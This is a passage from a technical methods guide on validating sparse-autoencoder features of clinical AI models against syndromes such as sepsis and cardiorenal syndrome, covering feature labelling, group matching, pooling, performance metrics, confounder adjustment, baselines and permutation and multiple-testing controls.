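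| A list of fever, worsening pain and drainage | Worsening or new symptoms | Flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or COPD (J44.1) |

The paper's main results list the last feature only as "COPD exacerbation", among the clinically plausible signs that a patient may die. Its example text mentions no lung disease and reads like advice on when to return to hospital. The labeller also gave it the code for a flare-up of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. A search for "exacerbation" would return both codes, which is probably how the labeller found them.

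The labelling instructions may have caused some features to receive codes when they should have had none. For a feature that detected formatting, the labeller had to base its search terms on whatever medical context was visible. For example, one feature received codes for complications of surgery, but its example text, "major surgical or invasive procedure" followed by a colon, looks like a section heading.

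Mu and Chen ran the labeller three times on each feature. All three runs agreed on whether a feature was related to mortality for 82.6% to 87.7% of features, depending on the configuration. This shows that the labeller is consistent, but it could be making the same mistake each time. Mu and Chen acknowledge that checking by clinicians would be stronger evidence. The labeller also labelled 71% to 80% of features as related to mortality, although the autoencoders learned from general clinical notes before any training on mortality. Mu and Chen had told it in the prompt that the model predicts death within 30 days, which may have made it more likely to label features as related to mortality. Someone looking for sepsis should therefore ask the labeller what a feature detects, without mentioning sepsis.

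Cardiorenal syndrome has no American ICD-10 code, so a labeller restricted to those codes could at best return codes for heart and kidney disease, and the tester would have to notice the combination.

### Choosing the right description out of five

Wesp and colleagues checked their labels with a multiple-choice test. A medical vision-language model, MedGemma 27B, wrote a description of each feature from its five selected images and their metadata. They then gave a separate copy of MedGemma the same images and five descriptions, one written for that feature and four for other features, and had it rank the descriptions by fit. Guessing would put the correct description first 20% of the time.

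The judge ranked the true description first for 141 of 250 features (56%) from BiomedParse, a model trained on biomedical images, and for 170 of 250 (68%) from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. Both results are far above chance, so the descriptions contain information about the images.

The test is easier than it sounds, however. The judge saw the same five images that the labeller had used to write the description, so a label could pass by describing those images well and still fail on new ones. The judge was also the same type of model as the labeller and probably misses the same things. The test used only the 250 most consistent features from each dictionary. The decoys came from unrelated features, and telling an abdominal CT from a brain MRI takes little medical knowledge.

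Unrelated decoys would seriously weaken a test of syndrome labels. If someone labelled FlatASCEND's sedation feature "sepsis" and the decoys were hip fracture, asthma, cataract and childbirth, a judge would probably choose "sepsis", because the records describe gravely ill people in intensive care. If "sedation during mechanical ventilation" were also an option, the judge should choose that instead. A useful test would draw its decoys from the look-alike conditions in the written protocol and show the judge new patients. The Wesp study can't show how well such labels work for disease, because its dataset covers normal anatomy and excludes pathological cases.

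### Searching from the syndrome

A search that starts from a syndrome doesn't need a language model. Duan and colleagues ran one for 16 ECG diagnoses. For each recording, they scored every feature by its highest activation anywhere in the recording. They then calculated how well each of the 8,192 features separated recordings with a diagnosis from those without it, and kept the best feature for each diagnosis. In the model's last layer, these features had a mean AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best single entries of the original 768-entry activation.

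They used the highest activation because many heart abnormalities are brief. A premature beat takes up a small part of a ten-second tracing, so averaging would dilute it. The choice is harder with health records, because the highest activation over a three-week stay can come from one stray event, while an average can hide a septic episode that lasted two days. A tester can limit the problem by scoring only the time window fixed in the protocol.

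The Duan team also ignored the direction of each association, so a feature with an AUROC of 0.1 counted as 0.9. A feature that is less active in patients with a condition can therefore rank as a top match for it. In a search for sepsis, a feature like CAST's "walks independently" might score very well because few septic patients walk independently, but it would be a poor match for sepsis because it indicates health. Reporting the sign of each association is enough to reveal this problem.

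The mean AUROC for the same diagnoses rose to 0.946 when the team combined all the features in a simple classifier instead of using a single feature. Information about a diagnosis is often spread over several features, so searching for the single best feature can understate how well the model represents a syndrome.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. Sepsis might be split into one feature for septic patients with failing lungs, another for those with failing kidneys and a third for those with low platelets. Each would nearly always be right when it fired but would miss most septic patients. *Glyph* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to several kinds of clinical data, describes this as common in standard TopK autoencoders, which produce fine-grained features and neglect broader concepts. Syndromes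 are broad concepts, so the problem affects them directly.

Absorption causes a general feature to miss some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has a general sepsis feature and a narrower one for sepsis from a urinary infection. The narrower feature's direction may already include the general sepsis pattern, which makes firing both largely redundant. Because only a limited number of features can fire at once, training then favors firing the narrower one alone. The general feature doesn't fire for urinary sepsis, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't identify those patients as septic.

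One response is to change the autoencoder. A Matryoshka autoencoder has nested dictionaries, and the smallest must reconstruct the activation by itself, which encourages broad features in it. CAST included this type, but it made little difference to the share of features that received an ICD-10 code. At the last ClinicalBERT layer studied, the share was 57.7%, compared with 57.6% for TopK. With the other language model, Clinical-Longformer, it was slightly lower than for TopK. The other response is to keep the dictionary and match the syndrome to a group of features.

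### Building a group of features

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared both kinds of matching. One-to-one matching picks the single feature with the highest $F_1$ score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of firings that are correct, the same as PPV) with recall $R$ (the share of true cases in which the feature fires). Many-to-one matching picks a group. Their method for this, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, treats every feature as simply on or off for each case and uses a score that can favor precision:

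$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary $F_1$. The authors recommend $\beta = 0.5$, which gives precision more weight, because other members of the group can make up for the cases that one feature misses. Applied to patients, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Let $y$ mark the patients who have the syndrome. Start with an empty group and a list $r = y$ of patients still to be explained.
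2. Choose the feature $z$ with the highest $F_{0.5}$ against $r$.
3. Remove from $r$ every patient in whom that feature fires: $r \leftarrow r \wedge \neg z$.
4. Count the group as active in a patient if any of its members fires: $\hat{y} \leftarrow \hat{y} \vee z$.
5. If the $F_1$ of $\hat{y}$ against the full list $y$ has improved, keep the feature and return to step 2. Otherwise drop it and stop. The search also stops when the group reaches a size limit $k$.

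An invented example shows why step 3 matters. Among 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis. Three features fire as shown below, and no patient without sepsis activates more than one of them.

| Feature | Septic patients | Other patients | $F_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 0.65 |
| B | 45, of whom 40 also activate A | 10 | 0.58 |
| C | 30, none of whom activate A or B | 5 | 0.44 |

Choosing the two features with the best individual scores gives A and B, which together find only 55 septic patients and still have an $F_1$ of 0.65. Matching Pursuit also starts with A, but then removes the 50 septic patients A finds. Of those who remain, B finds only five and C finds 30, so the procedure adds C and the $F_1$ rises to 0.84. Adding B as well would bring in five more septic patients but also ten false alarms, lowering the $F_1$ to 0.83, so the search stops.

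Klotz and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, with 312 annotated attributes, and on photographs of everyday scenes. Groups of up to three features scored higher than the single best feature for all four types of autoencoder they tried. Grouping the features with the best individual scores worked badly as groups grew. For one Matryoshka autoencoder with 2,048 features, groups of ten chosen this way scored 0.16 on the everyday scenes, compared with 0.40 for Matching Pursuit. Both figures are $F_1$ scores minus the score of an untrained autoencoder.

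Scores levelled off beyond three features, so the authors made three the default limit. When they raised it to 20 for the bird attributes, half of the attributes needed five features or fewer. They took groups of more than ten features as a sign that the autoencoder hadn't properly learned the attribute. A tester who needs fifteen features to cover sepsis should probably conclude the same.

A feature could match a label well and still represent something else. The four top images for a feature matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, and one contained no visible ball. The team also edited images to add or remove one attribute and checked whether the matched features switched on or off. Across autoencoders, better matching went with better responses to these edits for birds, but the two were almost unrelated for Matching Pursuit groups on everyday scenes. Matches for rare attributes could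 also be wrong. For birds with purple underparts, none of the four images that most activated the matched group showed the attribute.

The method would need some changes for patient records, because it counts any activation above zero as "on" and a long record gives a feature many chances to fire. Mu and Chen had this problem with discharge notes of about 5,000 tokens. When they summed each feature's activity over a whole note, more than 95% of the sums were above zero for some autoencoders, so an on-off score carried little information. A tester would have to set a higher threshold, using patients who are not in the final test.

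The harder problem is that the group fires when any member fires. This suits a syndrome that takes several alternative forms, such as sepsis with different failing organs, but not one that requires two conditions at once. If a model represents cardiorenal syndrome by activating a heart-failure feature and a kidney-injury feature together, Matching Pursuit can only join them with "or", so the group will fire for everyone with either condition. The tester could add pairs of features as extra candidates, each firing only when both members do. But a dictionary of 3,072 features has about 4.7 million pairs, and testing that many makes a match by chance much more likely.

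### A cardiorenal module named from its weights

A team can also group features without any label, by finding those that tend to fire together and then naming the group. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a "Cardio-Renal Metabolic Syndrome" this way in *HH-SAE*.

The HH-SAE data came from MIMIC-IV. The researchers used ICD codes to select patients with rare cardiovascular conditions, which they abbreviate as PCC/PGL, and added 50,000 other admissions, for a total of 50,530 patients. About 1% had the target conditions. Each patient was described by 29 variables covering demographics, vital signs, laboratory results and 20 common diagnoses. HH-SAE splits these variables into a general background, a layer of 2,048 narrow features called atoms, and a layer of 128 units that combine atoms. The autoencoder works directly on the 29 variables, not on the activations of a health-record model, so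 it finds patterns in the patient data and doesn't tell us what a foundation model such as Comet or FlatASCEND has learned.

The team grouped the combining units into five modules according to how they fired together. Module 3 has eight units. To name it, the authors followed the largest weights back from the units to the atoms and from the atoms to the original variables. They describe three "pillars":

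| Pillar | Atoms | Variables listed |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemical | 565 and 324 | Potassium, a hypertension code, a kidney-disease code |
| Physiological | 346 | Arterial pressure, glucose |
| Diagnostic context | 80 | A code for fluid and electrolyte disorders |

The list contains no code for heart failure or any other direct sign of it. It does include hypertension and arterial pressure, but millions of people with high blood pressure have healthy hearts. Chronic kidney disease in someone with hypertension and diabetes would explain every variable, since damaged kidneys often fail to clear potassium. The label "hypertensive kidney disease with electrolyte disturbance" would describe the list at least as well.

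The name is also based on a small part of the module. Its units draw on an average of 169.4 atoms each, the most of any module, and Wu and colleagues discuss four. A reader who picked a different four might choose another name. The weights also don't show which patients activate the module, or whether it responds to high or low potassium. Wu and colleagues write that the module captures a feedback loop between the kidneys and the heart, but a loop is a sequence of events, and the paper describes no dates or order among the 29 variables.

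The paper reports no comparison between Module 3 and any reference standard for cardiorenal syndrome, though it makes this kind of comparison elsewhere. In 3,820 patients with diabetes, Wu and colleagues checked patient groups against more detailed diagnosis codes, and one group agreed with the "stable" category in 83.5% of cases. For the rare cardiovascular conditions, they tested how well each layer identified the target patients. The layer containing Module 3 reached an AUROC of 0.538 by itself, barely above chance, while the general background reached 0.613. That result concerns a different diagnosis, so it neither supports nor refutes the cardiorenal label.

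The paper states that "discovered motifs still necessitate domain-specific validation". For Module 3, validation would begin with listing the patients who activate it most and checking how many had heart failure.

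## Scoring a match against patient records

To score a candidate match, the tester needs to know whether each patient meets the reference standard and how strongly the feature fired for that patient. The first comes from the written definition. The second takes more work because a sparse autoencoder produces a value at every event in the record, and one hospital stay can contain hundreds of events. The tester has to reduce these values to one number per patient, and the choice of method can change which patients score highest.

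### From many activations to one value per patient

Two common ways to score a record are to take the maximum or the mean of a feature's activations, though both have weaknesses in long records. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes a third option for language models, which is to use the activation at the last position, where the model has read everything before it. The maximum worked best on two of the paper's three text-scoring tasks and the last position on the other, so there is no safe default.

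Averaging only over the protocol's time window usually works better for syndromes, as the invented patients below illustrate. Each patient has 200 events, 40 of them inside the window.

| Patient | Activity of the feature | Maximum | Mean over the stay | Mean in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, septic | 5 on 20 events, all inside the window | 5.0 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| B, chronically ill, no sepsis | 0.6 on every event | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
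| C, no sepsis | 6 on one stray event outside the window | 6.0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The maximum ranks C first and the mean over the stay ranks B first. Only the window puts the septic patient on top.

If the window ends before the first culture or antibiotic, comparison patients who never had either have no end point. Using their whole stay would give them much longer windows than the septic patients. One solution is to give each of them an end point drawn at random from the hours when the septic patients' windows ended.

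Record length can also distort the maximum. A feature that fires at random on 1% of events will fire at least once in 39% of records with 50 events and in 99% of records with 500. Septic patients tend to stay in hospital longer, so this meaningless feature would appear to detect sepsis. Adding up the activations, as *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) does for text, has a similar problem because longer records have more activations to add.

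Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, built a compromise into the autoencoder itself. Their method learns up to four time windows for each feature within a 48-hour intensive-care episode. Each window is a bell curve $g(t)$ that fades towards its edges. Apart from a learned factor between 0 and 1, a window's score is

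$$s = \frac{\sum_t A(t)\,g(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t g(t)}}$$

where $A(t)$ is the feature's activation at time $t$. Dividing by the square root of the window's length means that sustained activity still counts for more than a brief burst, but less than it would in a plain sum. A steady activation of 1 scores 2 over a window of effective length 4, and 4 over a window of length 16.

### What the usual measures count

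Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have sepsis. The tester has chosen a threshold using other patients' records, and the feature exceeds it in 400 of the patients with sepsis and 950 of those without it.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Feature silent | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

These counts give very different impressions depending on the measure:

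| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of septic patients in whom the feature fires | 400 / 500 | 80% | False alarms; a feature that always fires scores 100% |
| Specificity: share of non-septic patients in whom it stays silent | 8,550 / 9,500 | 90% | Missed cases, and which patients cause the false alarms |
| PPV: share of firings that are correct | 400 / 1,350 | 30% | Missed cases, and the effect of how common sepsis is |
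| $F_1$: balance of PPV and sensitivity | 800 / (800 + 950 + 100) | 0.43 | Whether the errors are misses or false alarms |
| AUROC: chance that a random septic patient outscores a random non-septic one | (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 | 0.85 | The number of false alarms when the syndrome is rare |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.25 | Its chance level, which equals the share of septic patients |

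The AUROC calculation uses a shortcut that works only for an on-off feature, with ties counting as half. For a feature with graded activations, the tester would compare the actual strengths, without a threshold. The precision-recall curve plots PPV ("precision") against sensitivity ("recall") as the threshold drops from strict to lenient. The area under this curve can be calculated in slightly different ways; the figure here is average precision. The result of 0.25 is five times the 0.05 expected by chance, although it looks low next to an AUROC of 0.85.

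Plain accuracy is the least useful figure. The feature classifies 89.5% of patients correctly, but a feature that never fired would classify 95% correctly.

Specificity can be nearly as misleading by itself. In *GeoSAE*, Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026) used features from a brain MRI model to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. A classifier using one set of features, which the team had linked to other illnesses such as diabetes and depression, had a specificity of 99.7%. Its sensitivity was 0.4% and its AUROC was 0.507, so it was predicting "no" for almost everyone.

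PPV and $F_1$ also depend on how common the syndrome is in the dataset. If the same feature kept its sensitivity and specificity in an intensive care unit where 30% of patients had sepsis, its PPV would rise from 30% to 77% and its $F_1$ from 0.43 to 0.79. Enriching a dataset with rare conditions, as Duan and colleagues did with their heart tracings, would therefore make PPV higher than it would be in an ordinary clinic. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, but it does depend on how ill the comparison patients are.

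### Testing against similar conditions

Suppose 700 of the 950 false alarms come from 1,000 patients who have organ failure without infection. The feature is inactive in only 300 of these patients, so its specificity in this group is 30%. Its specificity among the other 8,500 non-septic patients is 97%. Overall specificity was high, at 90%, because most of the non-septic patients were easy to tell apart from septic ones.

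When the tester compares septic patients only with the organ-failure group, the AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.55. The feature tracks organ failure rather than sepsis, since it fires in 80% of patients whose organs are failing because of infection and in 70% of those whose organs are failing for another reason.

Scoring the feature as a match for organ failure supports this. Including the 500 septic patients, who all have organ failure by definition, 1,500 patients have it. The feature fires in 1,100 of them and in 250 other patients, which gives a PPV of 81% and an $F_1$ of 0.77. Part of that improvement arises because organ failure is more common than sepsis. The AUROC is 0.85 for both organ failure and sepsis, so testers can't use overall AUROC to choose between the two names, but they can use the direct comparison between the two groups of patients.

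The tester should repeat this comparison for every look-alike condition in the protocol and report each result separately, since an average could hide a bad failure in one group. Some groups will be small, so their results will be imprecise. With only 40 patients in shock from a failing heart, a specificity of 30% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Real features show the same pattern. *Glyph* tested features from CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results against 141 diagnoses recorded one to four years later. A feature for azotemia, a build-up of waste products in the blood that is usually a sign of poor kidney function, was the strongest marker of kidney disease. It was also associated with 65 diagnoses outside the kidney group, including heart, lung and liver conditions. A second feature, for impaired kidney function, had only seven significant associations,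 all with kidney diagnoses. On the four outcomes that both features predicted, the azotemia feature had stronger effects, with odds ratios of 1.77 to 2.87 compared with 1.09 to 1.54, so a search for the strongest association would have picked the less specific feature.

The reference standard can also unintentionally favor features that track severity instead of the syndrome. Yeo and colleagues compared the inputs their method highlighted with SOFA organ scores, using AUROC and AUPRC, to check whether those inputs were clinically serious. This is a sensible test of whether an explanation points to dangerous values, but it would not help identify a sepsis feature, because a feature that tracks organ failure from any cause would also score well.

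### Adjusting for severity, age and length of stay

A tester can use look-alike groups to check for confusions they can name in advance. Severity, age and length of stay are broader confounders, because they differ between septic and other patients in almost any comparison.

The most transparent approach is stratification, which compares patients only with others of similar severity. The table divides the 1,500 patients with organ failure by SOFA score.

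| Severity | Feature fires, sepsis | Feature fires, no infection |
|---|---|---|
| Lower SOFA | 60 of 100 (60%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |
| Higher SOFA | 340 of 400 (85%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Both together | 400 of 500 (80%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

The ten-point gap in the bottom row disappears when severity is held constant, so the feature fires more often in septic patients only because more of them are severely ill.

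Stratification runs out of patients quickly. Three levels each of severity, age and length of stay make 27 groups, which leaves an average of fewer than 19 septic patients in each. Partial correlation avoids this by removing the shared influence with a formula. If $r_{jc}$ is the correlation between feature $j$ and condition $c$, and $a$ is the variable to adjust for, then

$$\rho_{jc\cdot a} = \frac{r_{jc} - r_{ja}\,r_{ca}}{\sqrt{1-r_{ja}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{ca}^2}}$$

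Suppose a feature correlates at 0.40 with sepsis and 0.70 with SOFA, and sepsis correlates at 0.55 with SOFA. The numerator is 0.40 − (0.70 × 0.55) = 0.015, and adjusting for SOFA reduces the feature's correlation with sepsis from 0.40 to about 0.03.

Nerrise and colleagues used this formula with Spearman correlations, which compare ranks instead of raw values. They adjusted for age because brains shrink with age as well as with Alzheimer's disease. They calculated each feature's age-adjusted correlation with diagnosis, sex, a genetic risk factor and several other illnesses, then labelled the feature with the variable that had the strongest significant correlation. Without the adjustment, no feature received an Alzheimer's label, because every feature correlated more strongly with age than with diagnosis.

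The adjusted labels held up fairly well in a prediction test. Seven Alzheimer's-related features predicted who would develop the disease with an AUROC of 0.720, while the 13 features linked to other illnesses did no better than chance. But adjusting for age doesn't remove other influences. Of the 161 features in use, 26 were associated with taking memantine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. MRI scans don't record prescriptions, so these features may reflect the drug's effect on the brain, as the paper suggests for such medication, or the more advanced disease for which doctors prescribe it. Another 11 to 29 features, depending on the layer, were associated with the make of scanner.

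*Glyph* shows how much a broader adjustment can remove. It started with 4,463 significant associations between features and later diagnoses, and adjusted each one for age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol and smoking, plus ten other features strongly associated with the outcome. The adjustment used double machine learning, which removes from both the feature and the outcome whatever the other variables can predict, then tests whether what is left is still associated. Only 1,198 associations (26.8%) remained significant. A feature for ascites, fluid in the abdomen, lost 54 of its 68 associations, and features for low albumin, a blood protein that falls in many serious illnesses, each kept at most 17% of theirs. The azotemia feature kept 8 of its 11 associations with kidney diagnoses but only 20 of its other 65.

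The result depends on what the tester adjusts for. In *Glyph*, the association between an enlarged spleen and later liver cancer remained after the automatic adjustment but weakened when the team specifically adjusted for cirrhosis, which can cause both. However, an unexplained feature of the liver region on CT kept its associations when the team stratified by cirrhosis, bile-duct blockage, liver transplantation, gallbladder removal and high pressure in the liver's veins. That makes these five explanations less likely but doesn't show what the feature represents.

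Adjustment can also remove too much. Organ failure is part of the definition of sepsis, so a good sepsis feature should lose some of its score after adjustment for SOFA. The remaining score indicates whether the feature also responds to the infection. Length of stay is partly a consequence of sepsis, so adjusting for the full stay could remove a real effect. Adjusting for the number of hours or events before the window closes is safer. *Glyph* tried to leave out variables that might lie on the path from feature to disease, but its results were sensitive to the cut-off used to exclude them. The tester should therefore fix the list of variables in advance and report scores before and after adjustment.

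### Baselines a feature should beat

An AUROC of 0.85 is impressive only if no simpler method scores as well, so the tester should score several such methods on the same patients, with the same time window and reference standard.

The simplest baseline is a single input variable. For FlatASCEND's feature 658, the natural choice is a yes-or-no variable for whether the record contains a white-cell count in the top fifth of results. If the two score equally well for sepsis, the feature adds nothing to the laboratory test. Record length is another useful baseline, and Sainsbury and colleagues included it.

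A feature can be strongly associated with a disease and still repeat what doctors already measure, so a tougher test is whether it improves on predictions from established clinical markers. *Glyph* collected 411 of these markers from published research and tested whether adding ten of its own features per outcome improved prediction in patients not used for fitting. The average AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.774. For a later diagnosis of sepsis it rose from 0.673 to 0.706, but for dementia it didn't improve (0.871 before and 0.870 after).

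The next baseline is a simple classifier that uses how often each code occurs but not the order. Comparing against it shows whether the model's processing of the sequence contributed anything.

A single dense dimension, meaning one entry of the model's original activation, tests whether the autoencoder was worth training. In the last layer of their ECG model, Duan and colleagues found that the best features led not only on the 16 diagnoses already mentioned (0.88 to 0.78) but also on abnormal waveform measurements (0.90 to 0.83). The average for the diagnoses covers a wide range:

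| ECG diagnosis | Best single feature | Best dense dimension | Classifier using all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow heart rate (sinus bradycardia) | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.991 |
| Right bundle branch block, a conduction fault | 0.969 | 0.797 | 0.988 |
| Premature ventricular beats | 0.904 | 0.805 | 0.946 |
| Old or recent damage to the front of the heart | 0.836 | 0.647 | 0.919 |
| Thickened left ventricle | 0.684 | 0.631 | 0.875 |

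The frozen dictionary also kept its lead on PTB-XL, a separate collection that cardiologists had labelled, with a mean of 0.825 compared with 0.720.

Several details of the comparison favor the features, however. The team chose the best feature and the best dimension on the same test patients used to score them, so the 8,192 features had more chances of a lucky high score than the 768 dimensions. The labels for the main comparison came from keywords in machine-written reports, not from cardiologists. Dense dimensions also often did better in earlier layers. If each side uses its best layer for each diagnosis, the average gap narrows from about 0.10 to 0.07. For a thickened left ventricle, the best dense dimension (0.703, in layer 4) beats the best feature from any layer.

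The last baseline is a supervised linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the labels with access to the whole dense activation. A single feature will rarely beat the probe, and it doesn't need to. The probe estimates how much easily readable information about the syndrome the model encodes, and the gap between the two scores shows how much of that information the feature misses. For a thickened left ventricle, a probe on the dense activation reached 0.853, far above the best feature's 0.684. The model clearly encodes something about the condition, but no single feature captures it well. ECG criteria for this diagnosis typically combine measurements from several leads. Syndromes also combine several findings, so they may show the same gap.

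Duan and colleagues' classifiers using all the features together slightly outperformed the dense probes, averaging 0.946 against 0.929. However, the classifiers used max pooling on the features, while the dense probes used mean pooling on the activations. In a study of language models, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that max pooling did worse than mean pooling in nine of twelve settings on raw activations, but better in all twelve after a small network had extracted features. Some of the difference between the ECG probes could therefore come from pooling. A tester can check this by scoring both the features and the dense activations with each pooling method.

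Sainsbury and colleagues used the mean for both sides when predicting deaths, and their results were less favorable to sparse autoencoders. The AUROCs below are for all the features together, so they set a limit on what the dictionary retained and don't measure any single feature.

| Patients and data used | All SAE features | Dense activations | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
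| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT outpatients, one year of data, deaths within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| MIMIC-IV, full stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU, full stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |

The features did worse than token counts on MIMIC-IV. They also did worse among the outpatients, but that result is less certain because only 41 of them died. On eICU, the features did better than token counts and almost as well as the dense activations.

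The leakage that inflated the full-stay scores to nearly 1.0 also reversed the ranking on MIMIC-IV. The sparse autoencoder's features ranked first and token counts last on complete records, but the features ranked last on data from the first 48 hours. A tester who scored only complete records would have concluded that the autoencoder improved on the model's own activations.

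## Ruling out matches that arise by chance

A feature can appear to match a syndrome by chance in two ways. First, the best match from a search through thousands of features will score fairly well even if none of them is related to the syndrome. Second, medicine has so many named conditions that a reader or a language model can find a plausible name for almost any mixture of findings. For example, different readers could interpret low sodium, confusion, a diuretic and a raised white-cell count as sepsis, liver failure or worsening heart failure.

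Statistical methods can account for matches that turn up by chance when many features and syndromes are compared. Testers also need controls to check whether a meaningless match could be given a convincing name. They put deliberately meaningless features or syndromes through the same process and see whether these get convincing names too.

### The best of 3,000 meaningless features

Suppose no feature in a dictionary has any relation to the syndrome. Each feature's AUROC will still land a little above or below 0.5, because a limited number of patients never balances out perfectly. With $n_1$ patients who have the syndrome and $n_0$ who don't, the typical size of this error is

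$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

A meaningless feature exceeds 0.5 by more than 3.5 standard errors about once in 4,300 tries. With 3,000 independent features, there is about a 50% chance that at least one does so, so the best feature typically lies about 3.5 standard errors above 0.5.

| Patients with the syndrome | Patients without it | Standard error | Typical best AUROC among 3,000 meaningless features |
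|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 0.092 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 9,500 | 0.013 | 0.55 |

FlatASCEND's dictionaries are about this size. With ten cases of a rare syndrome, such a dictionary would produce an AUROC of 0.82 by chance, even if none of its features were related to the syndrome. Most papers would present that score as a strong result.

The best score that typically arises by chance depends far more on the number of cases than on the size of the search. With 50 cases, testing all 4.7 million pairs of FlatASCEND features would raise this score from 0.65 to no more than about 0.71. Cutting the cases from 50 to 10, with the original set of features, raises it from 0.65 to 0.82.

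The formula makes assumptions that don't hold for health records. It uses a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for extreme scores when there are few cases. An exact calculation lowers the 0.82 to about 0.81. The formula also treats the features as independent. Twenty features that all respond to kidney failure are little more likely to produce a high score by chance than one such feature, so the actual best score expected by chance would be lower.

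The formula is also inaccurate for sparse features, because they are zero in most patients and all those patients tie. For a feature that is zero in 90% of patients, the true standard error is only about half of what the formula gives. Repeat admissions make the true standard error larger than the formula gives, because ten admissions of one patient carry less information than ten patients. Measuring the chance score directly is easier and safer than correcting for each of these problems separately.

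### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test does this by breaking the link between patients and their labels and then running the search again.

1. Divide the patients into groups of similar severity, and keep all of a patient's admissions together.
2. Shuffle the syndrome labels among patients within each group, so that every group keeps its original number of cases.
3. Repeat the whole search on the shuffled labels and write down only the best score. If the real search tried several layers, pooling methods, thresholds or groups of features, the repeat has to try them all as well.
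4. Do this $B$ times, with $B$ at least 1,000.
5. Compare the real best score, $M$, with the shuffled best scores $M_1, \dots, M_B$:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge M\}}{B + 1}$$

The model and the autoencoder have to run only once, because the test shuffles the labels without changing the activations. Shuffling also preserves tied activation values and correlations between features, so the tester doesn't need to know how many independent features the dictionary has.

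When a feature is chosen as the best match from thousands, its score should be compared with the best score that thousands of features reach by chance. A common mistake is to shuffle the labels for only the chosen feature, which gives the chance score of a single feature.

Shuffling within severity groups is also important. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients and a feature that responds only to severe illness.

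| Severity | Patients | With the syndrome | Patients in whom the feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 600 | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 400 | 40 | 400 |

The severity feature's AUROC is 0.71. If the tester shuffles labels freely among all 1,000 patients, the best score is typically about 0.65 by the formula and exceeds 0.67 in only one shuffle in twenty, so 0.71 looks like a discovery. Shuffling within the two groups instead always leaves 10 cases in the lower group and 40 in the higher one, so the severity feature scores 0.71 every time and the p-value is 1.

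Two groups would usually be too few, since patients within each would still differ a lot in severity. If the groups are very narrow, some will contain only septic patients or no septic patients, and shuffling labels within those groups changes nothing. The strata from the adjusted scores are a reasonable starting point. A small p-value then means that some feature is related to the syndrome label beyond what severity explains. The reason could still be age, antibiotics or anything else the groups don't hold constant.

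### Bonferroni and the false discovery rate

A quicker method is to calculate an ordinary p-value for each feature and correct for the number of tests. *Glyph* tested 4,285 features against its 141 diagnoses, which makes 604,185 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 30,000 of these would be significant even if no feature predicted any diagnosis.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 8.28 × 10⁻⁸. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole study at or below 5%. The limit still holds when the tests are correlated, although the correction is then stricter than necessary.

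Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the results a study reports. In the usual Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the tester sorts $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and accepts the first $k$. Take ten tests whose five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.040, with the other five above 0.1. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005, so only one result passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so four pass.

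When controlling the false discovery rate, the p-value threshold depends on the data. *Glyph* used a Bonferroni correction to find associations, then retested them in other patients at a 5% false discovery rate. In the first held-out group, so many of the retested associations had small p-values that the threshold was 0.0346, about 400,000 times higher than the Bonferroni threshold used for discovery.

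Controlling the false discovery rate is reasonable when drawing up a list of candidates for later testing, but it suits a claim about one named feature less well. If a list of 200 candidates contains about ten false ones, a reader who picks the most interesting entry can't be sure it isn't one of the ten. A claim such as "We found the sepsis feature" needs a Bonferroni correction or, better, a permutation test on the best score.

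### Why a tiny p-value doesn't show specificity

A p-value depends on both the strength of an association and the number of patients. In a dataset with 5,000 septic patients and 95,000 others, a feature would pass *Glyph*'s threshold with an AUROC of about 0.52. That is too weak to count as a match for sepsis, but a paper could truthfully report it as significant after correction for 604,185 tests.

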